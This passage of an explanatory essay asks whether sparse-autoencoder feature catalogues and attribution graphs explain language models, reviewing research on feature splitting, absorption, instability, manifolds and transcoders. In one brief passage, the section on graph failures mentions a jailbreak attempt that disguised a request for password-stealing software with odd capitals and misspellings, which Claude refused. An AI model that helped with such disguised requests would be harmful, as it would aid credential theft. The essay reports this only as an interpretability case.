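This supports using the catalogue to explain single outputs. We can explain why Claude described itself as the bridge by saying that researchers had increased the activation of the bridge feature, even though the feature's existence is one more unexplained fact. But Gijsbers's examples concern particular matters: a fall, a bald man, and two clubs with no members in common. Even if unification is a poor definition of explanation, it may still be a large part of understanding a whole subject.

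### Naming beetles

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat unification as one of many qualities that various philosophers have thought make an explanation more likely to be true. They grade several ways of explaining networks as good, moderate or poor on each quality. Sparse autoencoders get a good grade for making testable predictions, a moderate one for tracing causes and for being hard to vary, and a poor one for unification and for appealing to general laws. The grades are the researchers' own judgments, made with a written rubric, and apply to the method as a whole, not to a particular catalogue.

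"Hard to vary" comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn it into a formula in which an explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E)$$

where *k* measures complexity. They credit sparse autoencoders with using the same catalogue for every activation in a layer. But some features have little effect on what the network goes on to do, so their strengths could be different without anyone noticing. Researchers also tend to enlarge catalogues, or allow more active features, without a clear justification. To take the London example, someone could add the missing boroughs one at a time and never have to change another entry. In the addition network, removing a single frequency from the scores does obvious damage.

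Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether counting and sorting a model's features is much different from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction using a bird guidebook, whose account of a species can be entirely accurate and still be "merely descriptive". Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that somebody has to catalogue the rocks first, but that at some point somebody has to build a theory.

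### Species before and after Darwin

Biology had a catalogue of species before it had a theory to explain it. In the eighteenth century, Carl Linnaeus listed roughly ten thousand plants and animals, arranged in groups within groups. People could learn more from this arrangement than from a plain list. For example, if you know that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal, you can expect the females to produce milk. But Linnaeus's system didn't explain why living things fall into nested groups, or why a bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same arrangement of bones.

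Kitcher presents Darwin's explanation of shared traits as a pattern of reasoning. Bats and whales descend from a common ancestor, and almost all members of that ancestral species had the bones that bats and whales now share. The trait is heritable and remained stable along both lines of descent, so almost all bats and whales have it. The same steps work for other groups and other traits, though not for every shared trait, since some evolved more than once.

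A second pattern adds natural selection. The ancestors varied, one variant left more surviving offspring than the others in that environment, and it spread until every member of the group had it. This pattern requires much more information, and biologists kept arguing about natural selection long after they accepted common descent.

Biologists now list about two million species, some two hundred times as many as Linnaeus did, and they understand living things far better than he did. Darwin's theory is short, but it didn't reduce the number of species on the list. He couldn't have got the theory from the names alone, and he also drew on fossils, animal breeding and the geography of species.

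For neural networks, the counterpart would be a theory of how training produces features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention research on how networks develop during training as one possible source of general principles. If that research succeeded, a catalogue of a billion features might be no more of a problem than a list of two million species. At present, the features are more like Linnaeus's groups. Broad features split into narrower ones, and there is no accepted explanation of why they split where they do.

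### The worm and the fly

Even a short catalogue can fail to provide understanding. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, few enough for a biologist to get to know them all, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete diagram of their connections in 1986. But the diagram shows only which neurons can influence which others. It doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is, or how neurons affect each other through chemical signals that spread outside the wiring.

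To find out how the worm backs away from a touch on the head, Martin Chalfie and colleagues killed particular neurons with a laser and watched what the worm could no longer do. They used the wiring to decide which neurons to test. A feature catalogue similarly helps researchers choose which changes to a network to try. But even a short account can fail to explain behaviour. People still can't derive most of what the worm does from a list of its 302 neurons and few thousand connections.

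In 2024 a consortium published a much larger wiring diagram, for the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its incoming signals and firing when the total passes a threshold. They took the strength of each connection from the diagram and used predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly identified neurons that the fly needs to start feeding.

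This is impressive by Kitcher's standard, since a single strict pattern gives conclusions that nobody had put into the list. It doesn't follow that anyone understands the fly's brain as a whole. Shiu and colleagues understand the feeding circuit better because they traced and tested it, and for the rest of the brain they have a program they can run. Researchers who study artificial networks have had such a program from the start, since a trained network is a list of weights and a rule for using them. They turned to features because the weights have no labels, and the catalogue provides labels but not the connections that made the fly's diagram worth simulating.

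### Words and grammar

A large English dictionary has hundreds of thousands of entries. Nobody knows them all, but hundreds of millions of people understand English. This looks like a counterexample to the first step of the argument against catalogues, that understanding a whole requires an account short enough for a person to grasp in full.

People can manage a large vocabulary because they also know the grammar. With 1,000 nouns, 100 verbs and the single pattern "the [noun] [verb] the [noun]", you can make 100 million sentences, and a speaker who knows those 1,100 words can understand nearly all of them at first sight. A new word fits into the same pattern. Words are mostly arbitrary, since nothing about dogs requires the word "dog", and no theory will make the list much shorter. Speakers learn the common words and look up the rare ones.

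Someone with a dictionary and no grammar could work out that a sentence is about a dog, a man and a bite, but not who bit whom. A reader who has only the labels of the active features is in much the same position, unless the catalogue also has features for who did what. Knowing that the decoder adds the features together doesn't help, because a sum is the same in any order.

So the first step is too strong. A very long account can still give understanding of a whole if the rules for using its entries together are short, and if a person can learn the common entries and look up the rest. A catalogue with a good theory could meet this weaker requirement. The existing catalogues don't, because their only rule is for adding up directions, which is enough to rebuild an activation but doesn't help anyone work out what the network will do with it.

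### Four colours

Mathematicians have faced a similar problem since 1976. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring countries must differ. Proving that six colours are enough takes a few lines. Every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. If we remove that country and colour the rest of the map with six colours, its neighbours use at most five of them, which leaves a colour for the country we removed. We can colour the smaller map the same way, removing one country at a time until six or fewer remain and each can have its own colour.

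Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken needed a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Other mathematicians have since reduced the number of arrangements to 633. The plan of the proof is still short. If some maps needed a fifth colour, the smallest of them would have to contain at least one of the arrangements on the list. But the computer check shows that any map containing one of these arrangements can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. The smallest exception could therefore be coloured with four colours after all, which is a contradiction, so no map needs a fifth.

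Mathematicians know from the list and this plan that the theorem is true. Many were still dissatisfied, because they could follow the plan and trust the computer without seeing why four colours should be enough. Kitcher's criteria don't account for their dissatisfaction very well, because the proof applies one strict pattern 633 times and reaches a conclusion about infinitely many maps, which ought to count as excellent unification.

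The plan of the proof also includes a demonstration that the list of arrangements is complete, which no feature catalogue has. Appel and Haken had to show that every possible exception contains one of their arrangements, because otherwise the computer's checking would not have proved the theorem. The largest Claude catalogue lacks some of the London boroughs, and nobody can yet predict which other concepts are missing.

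## How far the length of the list depends on the method

Mathematicians shortened the list of cases in the four-colour proof without changing the theorem, so some of its original length came from Appel and Haken's method. The same may be true of feature catalogues, because researchers choose the number of entries before training. If the network determined the number of features, a large enough catalogue would contain them all, and lengthening it would add nothing. Two such catalogues of the same network would also list the same features.

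### Splitting

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary computer data with letters, digits and a few symbols. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the catalogue with 512 entries had one feature for base64, the catalogue with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of the three responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third seemed arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings it responded to and found that they encoded ordinary text. Nobody had expected the model to distinguish encoded text from other base64, so in this case the researchers learned something about the network from the longer list.

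*Towards Monosemanticity* conjectures that the method would find an ideal set of "true features" if the catalogue could have unlimited entries, and that a shorter catalogue combines similar ones into broader features. If so, the network determines the final length. But the paper also reports that as the catalogue grows, some features split and others merge, which is odd if the small catalogue is just a coarser version of the large one.

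In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the conjecture on GPT-2 and on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They call a list canonical if it is unique and complete, and its entries can't be broken into simpler ones.

To test whether a smaller catalogue was complete, researchers added features to it from a larger catalogue for the same layer. If the reconstruction error falls, the added feature contributes new information. The error rises when the smaller catalogue already covered that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice. The researchers couldn't try every combination, so they sorted features by the cosine between each one's direction and its closest match in the smaller catalogue, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Features with a cosine below 0.7 usually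 reduced the error. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 catalogue, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the catalogue half its size. So over 40 percent of the longer list was new, and the rest mostly represented the same information as the shorter list in finer detail.

Some of the finer features matched several of the old ones at once. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A list of six entries, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two entries active at a time. A list of nine entries, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active entry, so a method that rewards a low active count favours the longer list. For objects with four properties that each have ten possible values, the two lists would have 40 and 10,000 entries.

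Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 catalogue. The new autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

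The list of parts is 21 times shorter than the list it came from, but it accounts for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. It also doesn't include which parts make up each direction, so someone would still need to store 49,152 combinations. At the same ratio, the 12 million live features in the largest Claude catalogue would reduce to more than half a million parts, though this is an extrapolation because Leask and colleagues didn't test catalogues close to that size. They conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete list of basic units, and advise researchers to pick the size that suits the task.

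### A label with missing exceptions

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that a broad entry often stops being accurate when narrower ones are added. One feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on words starting with S, and most people would label it that way from its examples, but it is inactive on "short".

A separate feature for the word "short" is active there instead. Its direction contains only a small component of "starts with S", but the feature is about five times as active as the S feature usually is, so it supplies about as much of the S information. Switching off the "short" feature badly damaged Gemma's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers removed the S component from its direction beforehand. Gemma could spell the word, but the catalogue held the first-letter information in the entry for "short",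 where nobody would look for it.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and they reproduced it with artificial data. Suppose a broad concept is present on 25 percent of inputs, and a narrower one on 5 percent, always together with the broad one. If each entry represents only its own concept, 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 entries are active on average. If the narrow entry's direction also includes the broad concept, the broad entry can stay off whenever the narrow one is on. The reconstruction is just as good, but the average drops to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A sparse autoencoder trained on these inputs learned the second arrangement. When the two concepts occurred independently, it learned them correctly.

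Absorption appeared in all of the several hundred language-model catalogues tested, and it was more common in catalogues that were larger or had fewer features active at a time. The measure counts only cases where a single other feature clearly takes over, so the true rate is probably higher.

A correct account of "starts with S" is therefore the label plus a set of exceptions scattered among the entries for particular words. Those entries have labels like "the word 'short'", which don't mention spelling, so the useful length of the catalogue is greater than its number of labels suggests. The exceptions also weaken the case for independent additivity, which was supposed to let a reader learn each entry without considering the others. They come from the method, because a simple classifier trained on the same activations, with the correct first letters supplied, did better than any catalogue's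 letter features.

### Nine catalogues of one network

A number called the random seed determines a sparse autoencoder's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

The entries have no fixed order, so the researchers paired each feature in one catalogue with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized the average similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Two catalogues of 32,768 entries for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42 percent of their features. Two catalogues of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, which is fifty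 times larger, shared only 30 percent.

When the small model's catalogue was built nine times with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in a typical catalogue had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Together, the nine catalogues would contain over 100,000 such features, three times the total number of features in one catalogue. Many of them had good labels, though they scored lower on average than shared features.

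Overlap also fell as catalogues grew, the opposite of what you would expect if they were closing in on a set of true features. It depended on the training method too. Catalogues trained with the older method, which penalises the total strength of active features, overlapped more than those that keep the *k* highest scores. Earlier researchers had found over 90 percent agreement for smaller GPT-2 catalogues of the older kind. Anthropic used the penalty for Claude, so its catalogue may be more stable than the Llama one, but its size would tend to make it less stable, and nobody can infer its actual overlap from these experiments.

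Bricken and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result when they compared catalogues of two separately trained one-layer models. The typical feature in one had an activation correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that features exist to some extent beyond a particular model. Both catalogues were small and made with the older penalty, so the two results don't contradict each other.

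The instability can also be read less pessimistically. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The others contribute little individually and respond mostly to rare details of spelling or wording, but as a group they occupy low-dimensional regions that do recur. The network determines these regions, while the seed determines how they are divided into features, so we learn little about the network from the individual labels there.

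### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

A catalogue could also be long because the text is varied. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much label scores depend on what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. The networks could no longer predict text.

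Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on these networks in the usual way and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each catalogue. To score a label, the model read passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks fit the label. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models (up to 6.9 billion parameters), but among the smallest models the trained ones still did better. As a control, the researchers gave every token a new random list of numbers each time it occurred. Scores dropped to near chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

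The likely explanation is that language is already sparse, and random layers may preserve enough of that sparsity for a sparse autoencoder to recover it. A feature that is active only on the word "man" is easy to label and score, whether or not the network has learned anything about men.

Trained networks have different features from random ones, but the label score doesn't reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models and stayed low in the random ones. A trained network's catalogue includes features that respond to a subject across many different words and features that respond to single tokens, and a good label score doesn't show which kind contributes to the network's computation.

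Forcing the Golden Gate feature changed what Claude wrote, so these results don't suggest that the feature is an accident of the text. They do mean that we can't tell from the label scores how many of the other 12 million entries describe Claude rather than English.

### Fifty numbers or a thousand animals

Even a list that is accurate, stable and specific to the network can be long because it misses a short rule. Imagine a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers for things like size, furriness and length of tail. The next thirty layers draw whatever those numbers describe, and don't need the concept of a giraffe to draw one. If you set the numbers to describe a unicorn, these layers would draw it, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

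If we now train a sparse autoencoder on the second half while people ask for every animal they can think of, it would plausibly find features called "giraffe" and "elephant", because each is rarely present and corresponds to a particular setting of the numbers. With more entries, it might add "fat giraffe". Every label would be correct, and you could use the list to tell which animal the network was about to draw. But the network's method depends on fifty variables that are nearly always all in use, and the training penalty discourages having so many in use at once. Even if each variable had only two settings, there would be 2<sup>50</sup> possible animals, about a thousand trillion, so the list could keep growing for as long as people thought of new requests.

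Unlike the animal network, which is a thought experiment, a language model performs a huge number of tasks, but only a few on any one input. A furriness variable is of no use while the model parses Latin. A complete set of variables for every task would be enormous, and nearly all of them would be irrelevant at any moment, so sparse features are a reasonable way to separate the tasks. A catalogue of limited size that must cover thousands of tasks may also do better with fifty entries for animals than with a thousand. But the pressure to keep the animal entries few weakens as researchers enlarge the catalogue, which they do to find rare concepts.

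The example also challenges a wider assumption, sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis, that everything a network does consists of operations on directions that each have a meaning people can understand. If this were true, a long enough catalogue would be a complete description of the network. There is plenty of evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions, but there are several reasons to doubt the strong version.

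It isn't clear what counts as a single concept. "Dog" could be one entry or several hundred, one for each breed, and no fact about dogs determines which. Some of a network's variables may also have no counterpart in the text. Computer programs, for example, often use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. If a network had one, we would have to label it by its role in the calculation, and the passages on which it was active might show no obvious pattern.

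The most serious doubt is whether a network needs a direction for each piece of its knowledge. A chess program can find the best move by searching many moves ahead, yet there may be no part of it that represents why the move is best, because its knowledge is in the search procedure. Similarly, some of the London boroughs missing from the Claude catalogue may have no feature for any method to find. If so, a catalogue a hundred times longer would contain finer and finer combinations of what it already had.

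### One angle or many features

The animal network is imaginary, but researchers have found cases in real networks where many entries stand in for one variable. The simplest shape that causes this is a circle. Suppose a network represents the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1, with the angle θ giving the date. The whole structure lies in a plane, and one number is enough to say where a point is on it:

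$$x=(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has *n* features for this circle, with directions spaced evenly around it, and may use only one at a time. Each feature covers an arc of 360/*n* degrees, such as early March. If a point is at an angle δ from the nearest direction, the best the feature can do is stretch its direction to length cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin<sup>2</sup>δ. Averaged around the circle, the error is

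$$\frac12-\frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}\;\approx\;\frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}$$

When only one feature may be active at a time, the error is 18 percent of the squared length with 4 features, 5 percent with 8, and about 0.6 percent with 24. It never reaches zero, so adding another feature always helps. If two features may be active at once, four (right, up, left and down) are enough for a perfect reconstruction. The list is therefore long because the method allows only one active feature, and readers could not learn from labels like "early March", however many there were, that the year goes round in a circle.

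In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, and the researchers found that it represents this count as a position along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. Each feature is active over its own range of counts, and these ranges overlap to cover the curve. Instead of learning every feature's range separately, a reader could learn the single fact that position along the curve represents the number of characters so far.

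In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked how much of a catalogue could be taken up by manifolds, which are curves, surfaces or higher-dimensional shapes. When they trained small sparse autoencoders on a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as the number of features grew, and levelled off only after dozens.

They then treated training as a problem of dividing a fixed number of entries among the network's features. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature is present on a share of inputs proportional to 1/*i*<sup>1+α</sup>, and that giving *n* entries to a manifold reduces its error in proportion to 1/*n*<sup>β</sup>. If β is larger than α, the returns on a common manifold diminish fast enough that new entries go to rarer features. If β is smaller, it pays to keep covering the common manifolds more finely, and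 the number of distinct features found grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

where *N* is the number of entries. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, a catalogue ten times as long finds only about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with a low β and all the others were simple on-off features. A catalogue of 100 million entries found 3 million features. The other 97 million or so had all gone to that one manifold.

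Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real catalogues are like this, because nobody knows α or β for a real network. The circle's error above falls as 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, so β is 2 and the circle would soon stop gaining entries. Structures with more dimensions are harder to cover. By the same reasoning, β is about 2/*m* for a structure of *m* dimensions, so with α = 0.5 the problem would start above four dimensions. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the sparsity penalty. Their experiments also gave a reason for optimism. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the autoencoders didn't keep using more features to cover the shape, and the loss levelled off early.

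### How common the curves are

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have done much of the research on this question, including the calculation by Michaud and colleagues. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes three outcomes from training on artificial shapes. In "shattering", every point on the shape gets its own feature. In "compact capture", a few features act as coordinates for the whole shape, like the four directions on the circle. In "dilution", which falls between the two, a moderate number of features cover overlapping regions of different sizes. The company observed dilution in real networks, where one feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end of a temperature curve and another, for extreme heat, was active at the other.

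That is milder than the 97-million-entry case, and it means that someone can recover some of the structure from an existing catalogue. Goodfire grouped features that tended to be active together, looked at the shape each group covered, and found several recognizable curves and surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B. A person could learn such a group as one thing and its members as places on it. This is a better way to shorten the catalogue than listing parts, because the shape shows how the members are related.

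Another approach is to look for the shapes from the start, as Fel and colleagues do with a block-sparse method that gives each entry several directions. On artificial data with known shapes, its blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance of each shape, while a standard sparse autoencoder's single features recovered about 53 percent. The comparison favours blocks, because the researchers built the data as a sum of low-dimensional shapes, as their method assumes. Their result for InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, is better evidence. They found that the network's well-known set of neurons for detecting curved lines at different orientations all read from a single continuous structure. A description of that structure and its orientation variable can replace a list of detectors.

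Goodfire calls curved geometry "abundant" but doesn't estimate what share of features belongs to it, and the company has an interest in the answer because it is developing methods to replace sparse autoencoders. Blocks saved bits on DINOv3, which suggests that such structures are common in vision models, where orientation, lighting and position all vary smoothly. A language model handles some quantities of this kind, such as dates, temperatures and character counts, but it also handles a great many names. The larger Claude catalogues included rarer concepts, such as particular boroughs and chemical elements, so the new entries can't all have been finer divisions of the same few curves. A network might well represent the order of the elements by atomic number, but knowing that an element is number 74 doesn't tell you that it is called tungsten.

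## From a list of features to how they act on one another

Suppose a longer catalogue did have an entry for tungsten. A reader could see that the feature was active when someone asked Claude to name element 74, but not how the network got from the number to the name. That depends on how features in earlier layers affect features in later ones, which the catalogue leaves out.

There are far too many possible effects to check one by one. A list of 34 million entries has about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> pairs, and checking one pair per second would take about 18 million years. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet catalogue covers a single point in the network, so its features can't act on one another directly, but two such catalogues at different points would have even more pairs between them. Independent additivity lets a reader learn features one at a time, but it doesn't help with pairs. Doubling the length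 of a catalogue roughly quadruples the number of pairs, even though the network still computes the same thing.

### Transcoders

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that then processes the information at each token. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the numbers at one point, so it can show what is present there but not how an MLP turned its input into its output.

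A transcoder imitates that step. Researchers train it to predict an MLP's output from its input, again with only a few features active at a time, and then use its features in place of the MLP's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, use a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If *x<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the residual stream at layer *ℓ*, the feature strengths *a<sup>ℓ</sup>* and the predicted MLP output *ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup>* are

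$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big)\qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, the training loss doesn't penalize the length of the list.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features across all layers. An average of 235 are active on each token, and the error is 21.7 percent. Ameisen and colleagues also trained a transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. When it replaced all the MLPs at once, the most likely next token stayed the same in half the test cases. They had left out cases where the original model was more than 80 percent confident, so the figure would be higher on ordinary text.

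Imitating the computation makes the account longer, because every feature in a cross-layer transcoder stores a separate direction for each layer it contributes to. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a public transcoder for Gemma 2 2B with about 2.5 million features over 26 layers. If the features are spread evenly over the layers, the transcoder contains about 84 billion numbers, roughly 32 times the number of weights in the model.

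### Building a graph for one prompt

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others on one particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between each pair of tokens. Hold them fixed from then on, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations.
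2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. On this prompt, the result now has exactly the same output as the original model.
3. Draw a node for every active feature at every token, for every token of the prompt, for every correction, and for the likeliest next tokens. The corrections are called error nodes.
4. Connect the nodes. With attention fixed, the effect of a feature *s* on a later feature *t* is the strength of *s* times a weight:

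$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The total input to *t* is the sum of the edges into it, so a reader can see exactly how much each earlier node contributed. But with 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 feature nodes and up to 2.8 million pairs, far too many to read.

So the researchers next prune the graph. To measure a node's influence on the output, they ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. They then multiply along each path and add up the paths. If features for Dallas supplied 40 percent of the input to a Texas feature, and that feature supplied 30 percent of the input to the answer, this path would carry 12 percent. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence removes around nine tenths of the nodes, and the number of edges falls by a factor of about 500. The remaining graph often still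 has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand and publish diagrams of the groups.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or memorized a link between the two cities. We can't tell which from the labels of the active features, because features for Dallas, Texas and Austin could be active in either case.

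*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), the companion to *Circuit Tracing*, reports both routes in the graph. On the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. That group and the Texas features both activate features that promote "Austin". The shorter route connects Dallas directly to Austin.

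The graph describes the transcoder, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, Claude no longer answered with a capital. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

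Anyone with the graph could have predicted that answer before running the model. Some philosophers take understanding to consist in this kind of what-if inference, which labels alone don't support. The researchers had also fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so it's less likely that they fitted their explanation to the results. But the tests were coarse. They changed whole groups of features by large amounts, and replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention.

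*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) also uses a medical example from Lindsey and colleagues to show why the connections between features matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with a headache, nausea and pain under the right ribs, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. According to the paper, one has to know which features activated which to tell whether the model reached this suggestion through a diagnosis or a superficial association. The graph of these connections showed a route through a diagnosis.

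Others can now repeat this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for drawing the graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations. According to *ADAG* (2026), a separate team found very similar two-step recall of capitals in Llama 3.1 8B. *ADAG* also automates the grouping and labelling that Lindsey and colleagues did by hand, but each prompt still needs its own graph.

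### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even for those prompts, they report a small fraction of what the model is doing.

Some of the failures come from the error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so a reader who traces a path back to one can't trace it any further. In one test, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd capitals and misspellings, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

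Holding the attention patterns fixed causes other failures. When Claude is asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C, it answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks the correct option. But Claude used attention to pick out that option, and the graph doesn't explain the attention patterns, so it leaves out the step that most needs explaining.

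Pruning loses information too. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared how much of the input to the important nodes remained at different levels of pruning:

| Nodes kept | Share of important input accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

A person can take in a graph of 27 nodes at a glance, but such a graph leaves out more than two fifths of the input. The default setting keeps 55 nodes.

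Finally, the transcoder may produce the right activations by a different mechanism from the model's. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in both, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer. Longer lists of features didn't help, and the sizes of the effects were further off with them.

### One graph per prompt

The Dallas graph is short because it covers one prompt. Like a catalogue, the graphs can be short for each input and still be very long when taken together. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced reader usually needs an hour or two to get the overall picture of a graph. Someone working full time could read one or two thousand in a year.

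Those graphs would share parts, since a Texas feature that matters in one prompt may matter in many. But feature splitting makes the shared parts hard to find. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features that promoted "during" became more specific as the transcoder grew. A reader who had traced how Claude came to write "during" in one sentence might find different features promoting it in the next.

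Ameisen and colleagues would like to find connections that hold on every input, as a wiring diagram does for an animal's brain. A transcoder does supply one set of weights of this kind, which they call global weights. When feature *s* adds to the residual stream and a later feature *t* takes its input from there, the size of the effect depends on how far the directions *s* adds overlap with the encoder weights of *t*:

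$$V_{st}=\Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{dec}^{s,\ell},\; W_{enc}^{t}\Big\rangle$$

The sum runs over the layers between the two. *V<sub>st</sub>* doesn't depend on the prompt, so in principle a complete table of these numbers would describe every direct connection that doesn't go through attention.

In practice, most of the table is noise. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly all of them overlap a little by accident. Among 30 million random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 1.6 percent, but each would overlap with about 17 others at least five times as much by chance. An accidental connection has no effect if the two features are never active on the same text, but it can still be among the strongest in the table. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many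 of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

They therefore reweighted each connection by how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

If two features are never active together, the result is zero, however large *V<sub>st</sub>* is. Under this new ranking, many more of the top connections for the games feature made sense. But the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together in text, and some connections with tiny weights rank near the top. It also misses connections in which one feature suppresses another. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people such as Michael Jordan switch them off. Because the two kinds are rarely active together, the formula gives the connection almost no weight, although it may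 be the reason Claude answers at all.

### Two-digit addition

Global weights are easier to interpret when the subject is narrow. Ameisen and colleagues gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten sums. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, and most of the connections among such features made sense.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along several routes at once. In one, which uses only the last digits, a feature that responds to a 6 plus a 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Other routes estimate the sum at roughly 92. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91.

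The step from "6 plus 9" to "ends in 5" is an entry in a lookup table inside the network. The network needs this intermediate step because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold, a feature's score is a sum of one contribution from each number. Its scores on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore add up to the same total as its scores on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two scores are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive too, even though neither of those pairs sums to 5.

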